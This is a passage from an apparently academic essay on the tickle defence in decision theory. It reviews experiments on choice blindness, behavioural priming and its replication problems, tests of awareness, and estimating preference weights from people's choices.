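Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to put people with intact brains in a comparable position. Each of the 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. Some had two seconds to look, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. The faces in the pairs used for the trick were fairly similar for some participants and clearly different for others.

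On the 7th, 10th and 14th pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the opposite face. After the participant pointed to her choice, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid her the card hidden behind the one she had chosen, covering the original with his sleeve. She picked up the card about two seconds after last seeing the faces. It showed the face she had turned down, and the experimenter asked her why she had chosen it.

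Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. Excluding them left 118 participants and 354 swaps. Participants showed signs of noticing only 46 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and clearly different faces, they noticed no more than 27%. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time, but no more with five seconds than with two. The similarity of the faces made no difference overall.

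The experimenters then interviewed everyone, starting with what they thought of the experiment and ending with a full account of the trick. Anyone who now claimed to have noticed something could pick out the photographs they thought had changed. Counting all these later reports, including those from people who also picked out the wrong photographs, brought the total to no more than 26% of swaps. The opening questions about anything odd added only one detection. Before explaining the trick, the experimenters also asked people who had noticed nothing whether they would spot such a swap, and 84% thought they would.

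Johansson and colleagues observed that people failed to report the change, often while giving reasons for a choice they hadn't made. They named the effect choice blindness, which suggests that people don't see the change. Critics have since argued that the difference between not seeing the change and not reporting it is important.

### Comparing real and false explanations

Participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not swapped. Three raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, scored them for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no differences, even though people could hardly have prepared reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Explanations after a swap were also about as long as the others, and people were no more likely to laugh or to have no reason to give. They questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5%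 of cases.

Some reasons fitted only one of the two faces. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair, which could only describe the woman on the card they were now holding. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as saying the woman was smiling when the face in front of them was solemn. People evidently sometimes kept their original reason after the swap, even when they didn't remark on the mismatch.

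In a second study a year later, Johansson and colleagues collected new explanations from 80 people and looked for subtler differences. They counted different types of words and applied latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that compares texts by the contexts in which their words tend to occur. They also encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, which raised the average length of an explanation from 20 words to 97. After removing the swaps that people noticed and some unusable recordings, they compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of false ones and again found very few differences.

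The 2005 paper raises the possibility that confabulation is normal, and that we need an argument for believing an explanation is truthful. The similarity of the explanations is not enough to establish this. "She has nice eyes" is true of many faces, so one person may say it because the eyes decided her choice, and another because she is looking at an unfamiliar card and needs something to say. But the comparison does suggest that people can't rely on the detail or confidence of their own explanations as a sign that those explanations are correct.

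Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, scanned the brains of 57 people while they chose between faces and silently explained their choices. The study was part of a doctoral thesis at Lund. Regions that people also use to think about other people's minds were more active when they explained a choice they hadn't made. No region was more active when they explained a real choice, although one might expect some to be if people had a special way of looking up their true reasons. Vogel tentatively suggests that people interpret themselves in both cases, but have to work harder at it when they didn't make the choice. The extra activity was all on the right side, which doesn't fit well with Gazzaniga's theory of a left-hemisphere interpreter. However, the comparison would miss anything the left hemisphere does equally for real and false explanations.

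### Jam, tea and political opinions

People seldom have to choose between photographs of strangers, and the choice has no consequences. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), the Lund group moved the experiment to a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and said which they preferred. Each container opened at both ends and held a different variety in each, so the experimenter could secretly turn the containers over before the shoppers tried their favourite again and explained what they liked about it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

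The group then tried the same thing with opinions. In a 2012 survey, people in Sweden marked how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current controversies. When they turned the page over, a patch of paper came away, exposing two statements reworded to mean the opposite beside the marks they had already made. Someone who had agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail might now appear to have agreed that this should be forbidden. The experimenter asked them to read out some of the statements and explain their position. According to *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), people detected about half of the reversals, and some argued fluently for the view they had just rejected. In a similar study shortly before a general election, the group altered people's answers on issues that divided the two main political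 coalitions. Participants noticed fewer than a quarter of the changes, and some later changed how they intended to vote.

These people may still have had real opinions. Johansson and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that they had none, since that would mean half the Swedish population had no settled attitudes on the most visible moral questions of the day. A person's opinion can be weak, or hard for her to recover from a mark on a scale and a confusingly worded sentence.

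People notice swaps much more often in some other experiments. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of them, and people answering questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, noticed nearly all of them. A smoker has felt her craving for a cigarette many times before, so it is more like a child's liking for a particular chocolate bar than a preference between two strangers' faces. The 13% detection rate in the photograph experiment therefore probably exaggerates how easily she could lose track of what she wanted.

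### Did people notice and say nothing?

In a 2006 comment on the Lund group's work, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that people might notice the swaps and keep quiet about them, which is called covert detection. A participant may not want to accuse the experimenter of cheating, or may think she pointed to the wrong card. The Lund group replied that people's reactions on learning of the trick made this unlikely. Many of the 2005 participants had been surprised, and a few could hardly believe it.

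In 2013, Johansson and colleagues gave further arguments that people weren't hiding what they knew. Hiding it should have shown in their explanations or in the confidence they expressed, and it didn't. People who missed swaps also didn't score especially high on questionnaires that measure compliance and the wish to make a good impression. These arguments are reasonable but indirect. Someone who thinks she made a mistake may feel no need to please anyone, and she can still describe the face in front of her with confidence.

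Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested covert detection more directly. Their 64 participants made choices on a computer, 41 between colour photographs and 23 between black-and-white photographs of women's faces. Each person saw 30 pairs, and for eight of these the computer later displayed the picture they had rejected. Participants looked at the displayed picture for five seconds while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised, and then explained their choice. After the experiment, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet.

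| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |

For the colour photographs, this is strong evidence that people had noticed the swaps. Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment but later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others had assumed they pressed the wrong key or the program had a fault. One was audibly surprised by the first two swaps, then gave reasons for choices they had not made.

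The evidence for faces is weaker. People identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and they also wrongly picked out about 9% of the unchanged pairs, so some of the 29% will have been lucky guesses. Many people may have noticed a swap and forgotten which faces it involved, because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. But many may have missed the swap, and the original experiment used faces.

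The pupil measurements, which were usable for 56 of the 64 people, point towards more covert detection. Pupils were wider on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not people reported the swap at the time. With the colour photographs, pupils did not reliably widen for swaps that people reported neither at the time nor afterwards, but there were only 16 such trials, from 11 people. With faces, pupils widened even for swaps that people never reported. Grassi and colleagues regard their results as conclusive evidence of covert detection. The results are convincing for the photographs. For faces, a wider pupil shows some response to the mismatch, but the person may not have been aware of it.

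The Lund group also has pupil data, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them. In 2013 Johansson and colleagues cited a study, then in preparation, in which people's pupils widened only on the swaps they detected. Pärnamets made a similar comparison in *Observing and manipulating preferences in real time* (2015), and he and others at Lund posted a paper on the subject in 2023. Vogel cites the 2023 paper as evidence against covert detection, because pupils hardly differed between undetected swaps and ordinary trials. Grassi and colleagues cite it as finding that pupils widened on undetected swaps, though less than on detected ones. Both descriptions could be accurate if the difference between undetected swaps and ordinary trials was small but reliable.

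Whether people speak up also depends on what they think of the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) had 77 students choose between pairs of faces on a computer, with a button to press if they had chosen the other face. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the experiment after the eighth pair. An actor playing a researcher came to fix it, and acted either confident and capable or obviously incompetent. On the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent researcher pressed the button, compared with 11% who had met the competent one and 13% who had seen no error.

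By the final swap, the groups no longer differed reliably. Marchant and colleagues found a similar short-lived difference in two later experiments. In one, with only 41 participants, the actor posed as another participant and criticised the laboratory in the waiting room. In the other, 442 people online read different welcome messages. In both, people with a low opinion of the researchers were also slightly more likely to press the button when nothing had changed, so they may have become more willing to blame the experiment for a mismatch without becoming better at noticing one. Still, participants did not report most swaps even when the researcher seemed incompetent.

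The best answer to the critics comes from an experiment by Vogel that predates both of the 2025 papers. Vogel recruited 200 people online and told half of them that the computer would sometimes show the wrong face and that their task was to catch it. People who had no warning missed 58% of the swaps, and those who were warned still missed 24%. Some of them may not have been paying much attention, as often happens online, but it is hard to explain the warned group's misses as politeness or reluctance to speak, because catching swaps was their task. The large drop is what one would expect if many people in the usual version either hold back or aren't looking for a change. Choice blindness for faces therefore seems to be real but less common than the original figures suggest.

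### Preferences after a false outcome

The 2013 experiment tested whether a swap also affects what people like later. Forty people chose between 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped three of their choices by hand. After explaining each of these choices, the participants rated both faces for attractiveness. They then went through all the pairs again, with no swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

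When the experimenter had given people the face they chose, they chose it again 93% of the time. After a swap, they chose their original face again only 57% of the time. The figure was 83% for swaps they had detected and 44% for the rest, so after an undetected swap people picked the face they had first rejected more often than the one they had first chosen. The gap between 83% and 44% may overstate the effect of noticing, since people with a weak preference are more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds anyway. The comparison between 93% and 57% avoids this problem because it includes every swap.

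At the end of the experiment, people rated the faces on a ten-point scale. When there had been no swap, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the one they had rejected. After a swap, the gap was only 0.2 points, mostly because the rejected face got higher ratings.

People had also spent longer looking at the rejected face after a swap, and people tend to like things more as they become familiar. To test whether familiarity explained the result, Johansson and colleagues openly gave 20 people the face they had rejected and asked them to look at it for ten seconds. These people returned to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for another 20 who had explained a swapped choice. This suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. But the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the test treated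 each person's three choices as independent.

The 2013 study doesn't show whether people changed because they believed they had made the choice or because they had explained it. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues separated the two in a later Lund study of political attitudes, published in 2018. Some participants only confirmed their altered answers, while others also gave arguments for them. Attitudes shifted in both groups and were still different a week later, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. It seems that people become more inclined to hold a position they never took when they explain it.

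Grassi and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which people see the mismatch, find the other option acceptable and change their minds. Some of their participants said the two pictures were so similar that it hardly mattered. This account may explain many of the shifts, especially between faces, but it fits less well with the effect of giving arguments.

Some shifts may also be changes in what people are willing to say in front of others. Vogel describes an experiment in which pairs of people looked at photographs and jointly chose a flatmate. When the experimenters swapped the photographs and a pair accepted the result, they tended to stick with it in later joint choices. But when the two people chose separately, their individual preferences hadn't changed. Perhaps neither wanted to reopen a question they seemed to have settled together.

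### Knowing a preference before acting on it

The tickle defence requires an agent to know what she wants before she acts. In a choice blindness experiment, the swap happens after the participant has chosen. She might have known which face she preferred when she pointed to it, and then been misled by the card in her hand. If she noticed the swap but kept quiet, she still knew what she had chosen. So even a very low detection rate would not show that people choose without knowing their preferences.

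A person with a clear preference in mind probably wouldn't lose it in two seconds, so genuinely missing a swap is still some evidence that she may have had only a faint idea of what she preferred to begin with. There is also some evidence on the other side. Grassi and colleagues asked people how confident they were in a choice before showing them the outcome, and people were more likely to report a swap when they had been more confident. They apparently had some idea of how firm their preference was before any false outcome could influence them. However, they rated their confidence after choosing, so this doesn't test the timing requirement either.

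The changes in preference matter more for the defence, because they suggest that people partly construct their desires when they explain themselves. This needn't be a problem if the construction is over before the next choice. In the smoking example, 260 of the 1,000 people want to smoke, and 180 of those have the lesion. Suppose a trick persuades a tenth of the other 740 that they once chose a cigarette, and they come to want one while explaining why. If the trick works equally well on people with and without the lesion, it adds 74 people to the group with the desire, only two of whom have the lesion. The rate of the lesion in the group falls from 69% to about 54%. But as long as the lesion affects smoking only through the desire, the rate is the same among those in the group who go on to smoke and those who don't. A smoker who notices her desire therefore still learns nothing more about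 whether she has the lesion from lighting up, even though the desire began with a mistake about her past.

The people in the 2013 experiment seem to have been in this position. They were wrong about which face they had chosen, but their ratings were a fair guide to what they now preferred. After an undetected swap, they gave the face they had first rejected a higher rating for attractiveness than the one they had chosen, and they picked it more than half the time in the next round.

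The defence faces a bigger problem if a desire forms only during or after the act. In another of Vogel's experiments, 80 people used a mouse to drag a cursor to the face they preferred. Sometimes the computer forced the cursor to the other face but then displayed the one they had originally wanted. They rejected it 59% of the time, with great confidence, and were much less likely to choose it later. Their belief about what their hand had done apparently influenced them more than their original preference.

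If people often work out what they want by seeing what they do, the smoker may have no settled desire to notice until she reaches for the packet. Until then she would be in the same position as the insurer, so her smoking would be evidence of her desire and therefore of the lesion. This is more plausible for someone trying her first cigarette than for someone who has smoked for years and wakes up wanting one.

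## Priming and other unnoticed influences on choice

Priming is exposure to a stimulus that later affects judgement or behaviour, supposedly without the person noticing the influence. Early experiments used pairs of words. *On the psychology of environmental preferences* explains that people recognise "nurse" as a real word faster just after seeing "doctor" than just after seeing "airplane", because thinking of one thing makes related things easier to bring to mind. In the 1990s social psychologists began to report the more surprising result that bringing an idea to mind could change what people did several minutes later.

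Priming looks like the most serious threat to the tickle premise. The shoppers who preferred the right-hand stockings at least believed those stockings were the best. A prime might work without producing any such belief. William James suggested in 1890 that merely thinking of an action can set it off, and later researchers built on this idea. If they are right, a word could make someone act without changing anything she wants or believes, and the route requirement would fail.

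Priming is a threat of this kind only if its effects are real and bypass desire. Psychologists have argued mostly about whether the effects are real.

### Walking speed

In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows asked people to make sentences out of scrambled words. For some of them, the words included several connected with old age. When they left, a researcher in the corridor secretly timed their walk over about ten metres. Those who had seen the words about old age took roughly a second longer. In another experiment, people who had unscrambled words about politeness waited longer before interrupting a conversation.

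In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the walking experiment with 120 students in Brussels, twice as many people as in the original. They replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors. Students who had seen the words about old age took 6.27 seconds on average and the others took 6.39, which is not a significant difference.

Doyen and colleagues suspected that the original experimenters had known which people were primed and had treated them differently. They recruited ten new experimenters and told half that primed people would walk more slowly and the other half that primed people would walk faster. The first person each experimenter tested was an accomplice who behaved as the experimenter expected. When experimenters expected slowness, primed people took 6.95 seconds and unprimed people took 6.52. When experimenters expected speed, the sensors showed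 no reliable difference, although the experimenters' stopwatches recorded primed people walking faster.

Doyen and colleagues conclude that the prime affects walking speed only when something else in the situation, such as the experimenter's manner, encourages the same change. This may be right, but the second experiment had only 50 participants, so it is weak evidence that the words had any effect.

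The people who slowed down were partly aware of it. When asked to compare their speed with their usual speed on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant no change, they rated themselves about 7 points on the slow side. This shows only that they knew something about their behaviour afterwards, and walking speed is hardly a decision. To test the tickle premise, the experimenters would have had to ask participants, before they set off, whether they felt like hurrying.

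The failed replication damaged the whole field of priming research. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had praised the walking experiment in his 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In 2012 he warned priming researchers that he saw a "train wreck looming", and ten years later he considered the field effectively dead, according to the historian Ruth Leys in the interview *I am certain psychology will see many more train wrecks* (Sutton, 2024).

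Newell and Shanks list two more failures to reproduce the walking result. They also describe a study in which people who had recalled doing something unethical were more likely to take an antiseptic wipe, as if to clean themselves. Taking a wipe is at least a choice, but the only published attempt to repeat that study had failed four times.

### Wine and money

Adrian North, David Hargreaves and Jennifer McKendrick reported a more realistic example in 1997. For two weeks they played French accordion music and German beer-hall music on alternate days beside a supermarket display of French and German wines. On days with French music, shoppers bought 40 bottles of French wine and 8 of German. On days with German music, they bought 12 of French and 22 of German. Only six of the 44 shoppers who agreed to answer questions said the music had affected their choice.

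The study is small and may overstate the effect of the music. But even if the effect was this large, it is not surprising that shoppers missed it, because each of them heard only one kind of music. *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell's reply to commentaries on the 2014 article, discusses a similar example from Robin Hogarth. A couple having a romantic dinner may deny that the lighting affected how they behaved. An experimenter who has watched many couples under bright and dim lights may disagree. The couple have seen only one level of lighting, so they have no basis for comparison.

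A shopper influenced by French music may still have known that she wanted a French wine. North and colleagues found that the music made shoppers think of France, which may well make a shopper want French wine. If she buys it because she wants it, the tickle defence applies to her, even though she doesn't know that the music made her want it.

Reminders of money became another popular prime. In 2006 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported that such reminders made people less helpful and less willing to ask for help. Another group later reported that a faint picture of banknotes behind on-screen instructions made people more favourable to the existing social system. In 2014 a large collaboration called Many Labs repeated the banknote experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found essentially no effect. The experiment measured an attitude, so even a successful replication would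 have been evidence that primes change what people think, and the tickle defence can handle that kind of influence.

### The meta-analyses

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. The averages below are values of d, the difference between the primed and unprimed groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. With a d of 0.37, a randomly chosen primed person would show more of the behaviour than a randomly chosen unprimed person about 60% of the time.

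Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, in *On Priming Action*, summarise a 2016 meta-analysis of priming with words connected with actions or goals. They combined 352 effects from 133 studies and found an average effect size of about 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the method. They thought a preference for publishing positive results had biased this average only minimally.

*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covered more kinds of prime, including money, religion and stereotypes, and checked for bias in more ways. It included 862 effects from 351 studies. The average effect was 0.37, and it was about the same for primes that named a behaviour, such as "achieve", as for primes that didn't, such as "church". The table gives the main estimates.

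| Estimate | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| All studies, uncorrected | 0.37 |
| Unpublished reports only | 0.26 |
| Corrected for small studies, first method | 0.15 |
| Corrected for small studies, second method | 0.29 |
| Assuming severe bias against all non-significant results | 0.27 |
| Assuming severe bias against everything except significant positive results | 0.03 |
| Assuming that significant results are 10,000 times more likely to be published | 0.14 |
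| Preregistered studies only | 0.02 |

Small studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies that found nothing went unpublished. Both corrections for small studies use this pattern to estimate the effect that would be found in a study so large that chance played no part. When Dai and colleagues applied the first of these only to primes that name a behaviour, which are close to the ones in the 2016 meta-analysis, the estimate fell to 0.10 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The bias in the earlier average may therefore have been more than minimal.

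The choice between 0.27 and 0.03 depends on which results one thinks went unpublished. Dai and colleagues prefer the assumption behind 0.27, that researchers publish significant results in either direction, because their data include negative effects. However, priming researchers nearly always predict a direction, and someone who expects words about old age to slow people down has little reason to publish a result showing that they speed people up. Still, Dai and colleagues also found a significant effect with another method, even when they assumed severe bias towards positive results.

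The preregistered studies are more worrying because their average effect was close to zero. Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypothesis and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a positive result. Only three of the 224 reports in the meta-analysis mentioned preregistration, and they contributed 13 effects. An earlier meta-analysis of money priming found the same pattern, with an average effect of 0.31 overall and 0.01 in preregistered studies.

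Dai and colleagues say that 13 effects are too few to be decisive, "if informative at all", and that people who replicate studies can make choices that produce false negatives. The number is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the preregistered studies runs from −0.20 to 0.24, and its upper end is well below the average of 0.37 for the other studies. The preregistered studies also give researchers the least room to produce an effect by accident.

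Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a blog post, criticises the meta-analysis in detail. One of its better points is that an average above zero does not make an effect dependable. The underlying effects in the meta-analysis had a standard deviation of about 0.4, which implies that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 1.2, and that nearly a fifth of effects would go in the wrong direction. The post also points out that many of the original experiments were too small. If the true effect were 0.37, an experiment with 30 people in each group would have only about a 30% chance of finding it, so a literature full of successful small experiments is suspicious.

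The most reasonable conclusion is that some primes probably affect behaviour somewhat, but that nobody has shown which ones do so reliably. Even that conclusion is only indirectly relevant to the tickle defence. In 84% of the effects that Dai and colleagues collected, people could see the prime, and 35% of the effects concerned how well people performed a task. *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, for example, tests the claim that people answer more general knowledge questions correctly after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. Its experiments failed to reproduce the effect, which would in any case be an effect on performance rather than on choice.

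### Testing whether someone noticed

To show that a real priming effect is also unconscious, an experimenter has to find out what people noticed. Newell and Shanks propose the following criteria for a good test of awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Answers should not depend on things that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter |
| Relevance | Questions should be only about information that bears on the behaviour |
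| Immediacy | Questions should come during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards |
| Sensitivity | Questions should make it as easy as possible to retrieve what one knows, for instance by giving the same cues as the task |

In a separate check for their 1996 walking experiment, Bargh and colleagues had 19 people do the sentence task and then answer a series of questions. The first asked about the purpose of the study, and the last asked whether they had noticed any connection between the words and age. Only one person showed any awareness of the connection.

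The check does fairly well on immediacy, because the questions came straight after the task, but worse on relevance. Newell and Shanks argue that only the last question was relevant. A person might have many ideas about a study's purpose without noticing anything about age, and her answers to the other questions would only add noise. Bargh and colleagues also didn't report the answers separately for people who had and hadn't seen the words about old age, so readers can't tell whether the groups differed.

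Reliability is uncertain, since a participant who had noticed the theme might keep quiet to avoid spoiling the experiment. Sensitivity is the clearest failure, because an open question requires people to come up with the answer themselves. Doyen and colleagues instead showed people pictures of an athlete, an Arab person, a disabled person and an elderly person, and asked which category the task might have involved. In their first experiment, only four people in the primed group had said that the sentences were about old people, but the group chose the elderly person more often than chance would predict.

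This suggests that the earlier check missed some awareness. But in the picture test, the words might have made the elderly person seem like the natural choice without the participant realising why, so a correct answer could be another effect of the prime rather than a sign of awareness. The students were also taking a psychology course, which may have made them unusually suspicious.

Tests of whether people can see a stimulus have a different problem, which is that they may underestimate what people can see. In one experiment that Newell and Shanks discuss, Ran Hassin and colleagues flashed an Israeli flag for 16 milliseconds before each of several political questions. When later asked to tell the flag from a scrambled version, participants did no better than chance. But such tests are hard and dull, and people may stop trying. When Michael Pratte and Jeffrey Rouder mixed in easy trials to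 keep participants motivated, the participants became better at identifying the hard images.

Some researchers try to rule out participants who saw the stimulus by excluding everyone who scores above chance on the visibility test. Shanks and Newell reply that scores on any short test depend partly on luck, so some people who can see the stimulus will still score at chance. When the stimulus affects these people's behaviour, the experimenter wrongly counts the effect as unconscious.

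### Replies from the commentaries

Newell and Shanks's criteria are sensible, but a critic can use them to reject almost any claim of unconscious influence. Uhlmann points out in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition* that researchers usually infer unconsciousness from a failure to find awareness. A sceptic can always say that a better test would have found some. Uhlmann thinks both sides should bear an equal burden of proof, and that researchers should not assume people are aware of an influence just because nobody has proved otherwise.

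Uhlmann also offers evidence that doesn't depend on failing to find awareness. In several experiments, priming effects shrank or reversed when people noticed the prime or suspected someone was trying to influence them. Uhlmann takes this as a sign that the effects occur because people don't notice. Shanks and Newell reply that becoming more aware of a stimulus could change its effect for many reasons, even if people were weakly aware of it all along. They are right that the inference isn't conclusive, though Uhlmann's explanation is natural. For the tickle defence, it matters more that people who correct for a prime must have some idea of the judgement or impulse they are correcting.

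In their commentary, Sher and Winkielman (2014) describe these studies as attempts to separate what people know from what they know about their own knowledge. They also warn that research on unconscious influence has perverse incentives. A researcher who wants a striking result benefits from finding an effect on behaviour and from failing to find awareness, so she has little reason to improve her test of awareness.

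*Better tests of consciousness are needed*, a commentary otherwise sympathetic to the proposed criteria, raises the objection most relevant to the tickle defence. It argues that someone who can correctly report what influenced her may not have been conscious of it when she decided, and that this knowledge may have played no part in her decision. Shanks and Newell accept that many tests pick up knowledge that people may have constructed afterwards. They suggest checking whether reports predict choices better than emotional or bodily reactions do. This would help, but a report made after the choice still can't establish that the person was conscious of the influence when she chose.

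Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and E. J. Masicampo take a middle position in a commentary on Newell and Shanks. They had earlier reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's conscious thoughts and then observed what they did. In many cases the thoughts affected behaviour, but no case ruled out an important contribution from unconscious processes. The three suspect that nearly all behaviour involves both. Their findings partly support the tickle defence, because they show that conscious thoughts can influence action. But the findings don't establish the route requirement, which says that the common cause can influence action only through such thoughts.

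### Primes that change a desire

Newell and Shanks distinguish the information that triggers a person's decision from the earlier events that gave her that information. Suppose your mother told you as a child that spinach is full of iron, and you now believe that spinach is healthy. You may have forgotten what she said, but when you order spinach, you know you are ordering it because you think it is healthy. Newell and Shanks think it would be wrong to call her remark an unconscious influence on your decision.

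Some commentators thought this dismissed forgotten causes too easily, but the distinction is the right one for the tickle defence. A person can know the desire that a prime gave her without having noticed the prime, like the cinema-goer who notices her craving but not the POPCORN signal. A test of awareness that meets all four criteria could therefore show that people were completely unaware of a prime without counting against the tickle premise.

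To find out whether a prime works through desire, an experimenter has to measure the desire as well as the act. Suppose French music raises the share of shoppers who buy French wine from 40% to 60%. Before reaching the shelf, each shopper rates how much she wants a French wine. The experimenter then compares shoppers who gave the same rating but heard different music. If they are equally likely to buy French wine, the music worked through a desire they could report. If those who heard French music are still more likely to buy it, the music either did something else as well or changed the desire in a way the rating missed. This tests the first line of Khan's derivation, with the music as the common cause and the rating as a rough measure of the agent's desires.

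The flag experiment comes fairly close to this design. Hassin and colleagues measured people's political attitudes and voting intentions and later found out how they had voted in a general election. According to Newell and Shanks, the flag affected all three. If so, a voter influenced by the flag could have said before the election what she thought and how she meant to vote. Newell and Shanks doubt that the flag was invisible, but that doesn't matter here. However, the flag could affect both attitudes and votes without the attitudes explaining the votes. To test whether they do, one would have to compare the votes of people with the same attitudes who had and hadn't been shown the flag. It would also be surprising if such a brief image affected a vote some time later, and the result needs replication.

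Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julie Wilbarger reported a more direct example in 2005. They showed people happy or angry faces too briefly to notice, then gave them a fruit drink. Thirsty people who had been shown happy faces poured and drank more. In a second experiment, thirsty people took a sip and answered questions about the drink. Those who had been shown happy faces wanted more of it and were willing to pay more for it. In both experiments, the researchers found no change in how people said they felt.

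The faces changed people's behaviour without changing their mood ratings, but people could report wanting the drink, and that desire is what the tickle defence requires. The people who approached the boa constrictor in the 1967 experiment may also have been able to report that they were willing to go closer, but the experimenters asked about their fear instead. Winkielman and colleagues' experiments were small, however, and measured wanting and drinking in different people, so they can't show that the faces affected drinking only by making people want the drink.

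The meta-analyses provide some indirect evidence. Weingarten and colleagues found that primes had stronger effects when people valued the behaviour or goal. In Dai and colleagues' data, primes that named a behaviour had an average effect of about 0.38 when the experimenters did not change the behaviour's value. When they made the behaviour less attractive, the estimate was −0.45, so people tended to do the opposite. If a prime simply set off a movement, its effect should not depend on whether the movement was worth making.

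However, this comparison doesn't rule out that a prime might set off an action directly and that people hold it back when they have a reason to. Dai and colleagues suggest that making a behaviour less attractive motivates people to control it. On this account, desire can stop the action but doesn't produce it, so the route requirement would still fail whenever someone had no reason to hold the action back. The evidence is also limited, because 89% of the studies didn't manipulate the value of the behaviour.

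### Primes and cues that bypass desire

The clearest candidate for an influence that bypasses desire comes from an experiment by Navindra Persaud and Peter McLeod, which Shanks and Newell describe. A screen briefly showed either "b" or "h", and participants had to name the letter that did not appear. They did this fairly well when the letter was visible for 15 milliseconds. When it was visible for only 5 to 10 milliseconds, they tended to name the letter that had appeared, the opposite of what they were trying to do.

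The participants wanted to give the right answer, because the experimenters had told them to, and the flash did not change that desire. But it may have given them a hunch. If "b" came to mind and a participant took this as a sign that "b" was the right answer, the flash influenced her through a belief that she might have been able to report. Other experimenters have not obtained the same result with this kind of task. Shanks and Newell also note that when people were asked to name the letter, they could do so correctly at the same short durations, which researchers would normally count as evidence that they had seen it.

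Habits are a more familiar example. In a commentary on the 2014 article, Javier Bernacer and colleagues argue that a pianist makes many decisions while playing without being conscious of them, but can take back control when something goes wrong. Shanks and Newell reply that a pianist doesn't decide to play each note. They think cues trigger habits, whereas people make decisions because of the outcome they expect. Anthony Dickinson showed the difference in rats trained to press a lever for food. Once pressing had become a habit, they kept pressing even after the experimenters had made the food unattractive by pairing it with poison.

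If people have habits like this, the route requirement can fail in ordinary life, without hidden words or flashing letters. Someone who has smoked for years may light a cigarette when the phone rings, although she doesn't particularly want one. If the lesion strengthens such habits, smoking is evidence of the lesion even among people with the same desire to smoke.

Shanks and Newell would say that she hasn't made a decision. This helps the tickle defence somewhat, because evidential decision theory is about what to choose, and it doesn't apply to someone who lights up without thinking. By the time she notices the cigarette in her hand, she already has the bad news. The habit is harder to set aside if she stops to think about whether to smoke and the ringing phone still makes her more likely to do it. She is then making a choice, and her desires may not explain all of the pull towards the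 cigarette. But once she has stopped to think, she may also notice the pull. If she can tell how strong it is before she decides, it can serve as a tickle even though it isn't quite a desire.

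## Self-reports checked against models fitted to people's choices

Most of the experiments described so far asked people what had influenced their choices. To find out whether people know what they want, a researcher needs a measure of their desires that doesn't depend on what they say, such as one estimated from a long record of their choices.

### Estimating weights from choices

The researcher records many of a person's choices between options that differ in several ways, and uses them to estimate each feature's attribute weight, which is how much that feature counted in the choices. The researcher then asks the person how much each feature counted and compares the answers with the estimates. Researchers have since applied the same method to language models.

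Suppose Anna is looking for a home to rent, and every home has a score from 0 to 1 for size, quiet and kitchen quality. In the simplest model, the value of a home to her is

V = w₁ × size + w₂ × quiet + w₃ × kitchen

where the w's are her attribute weights. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model gives only a probability that she will choose home A over home B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

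The number β measures how reliably she chooses the home that is worth more to her. If β is 0, she chooses at random.

Suppose her weights are 0.8 for size, 0.4 for quiet and 0 for the kitchen. A large, noisy home with a terrible kitchen is worth 0.8 to her, and a tiny, quiet one with a superb kitchen is worth 0.4. If β is 5, she will choose the large one 88% of the time. The researcher doesn't know her weights, but a computer can search for the ones that best fit all her choices.

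Anna then says how much she cared about each attribute. The table compares the fitted weights with two answers she might give.

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Anna's report | Report if she mixes up quiet and kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Quiet | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Correlation with fitted weights | | 0.94 | 0.19 |

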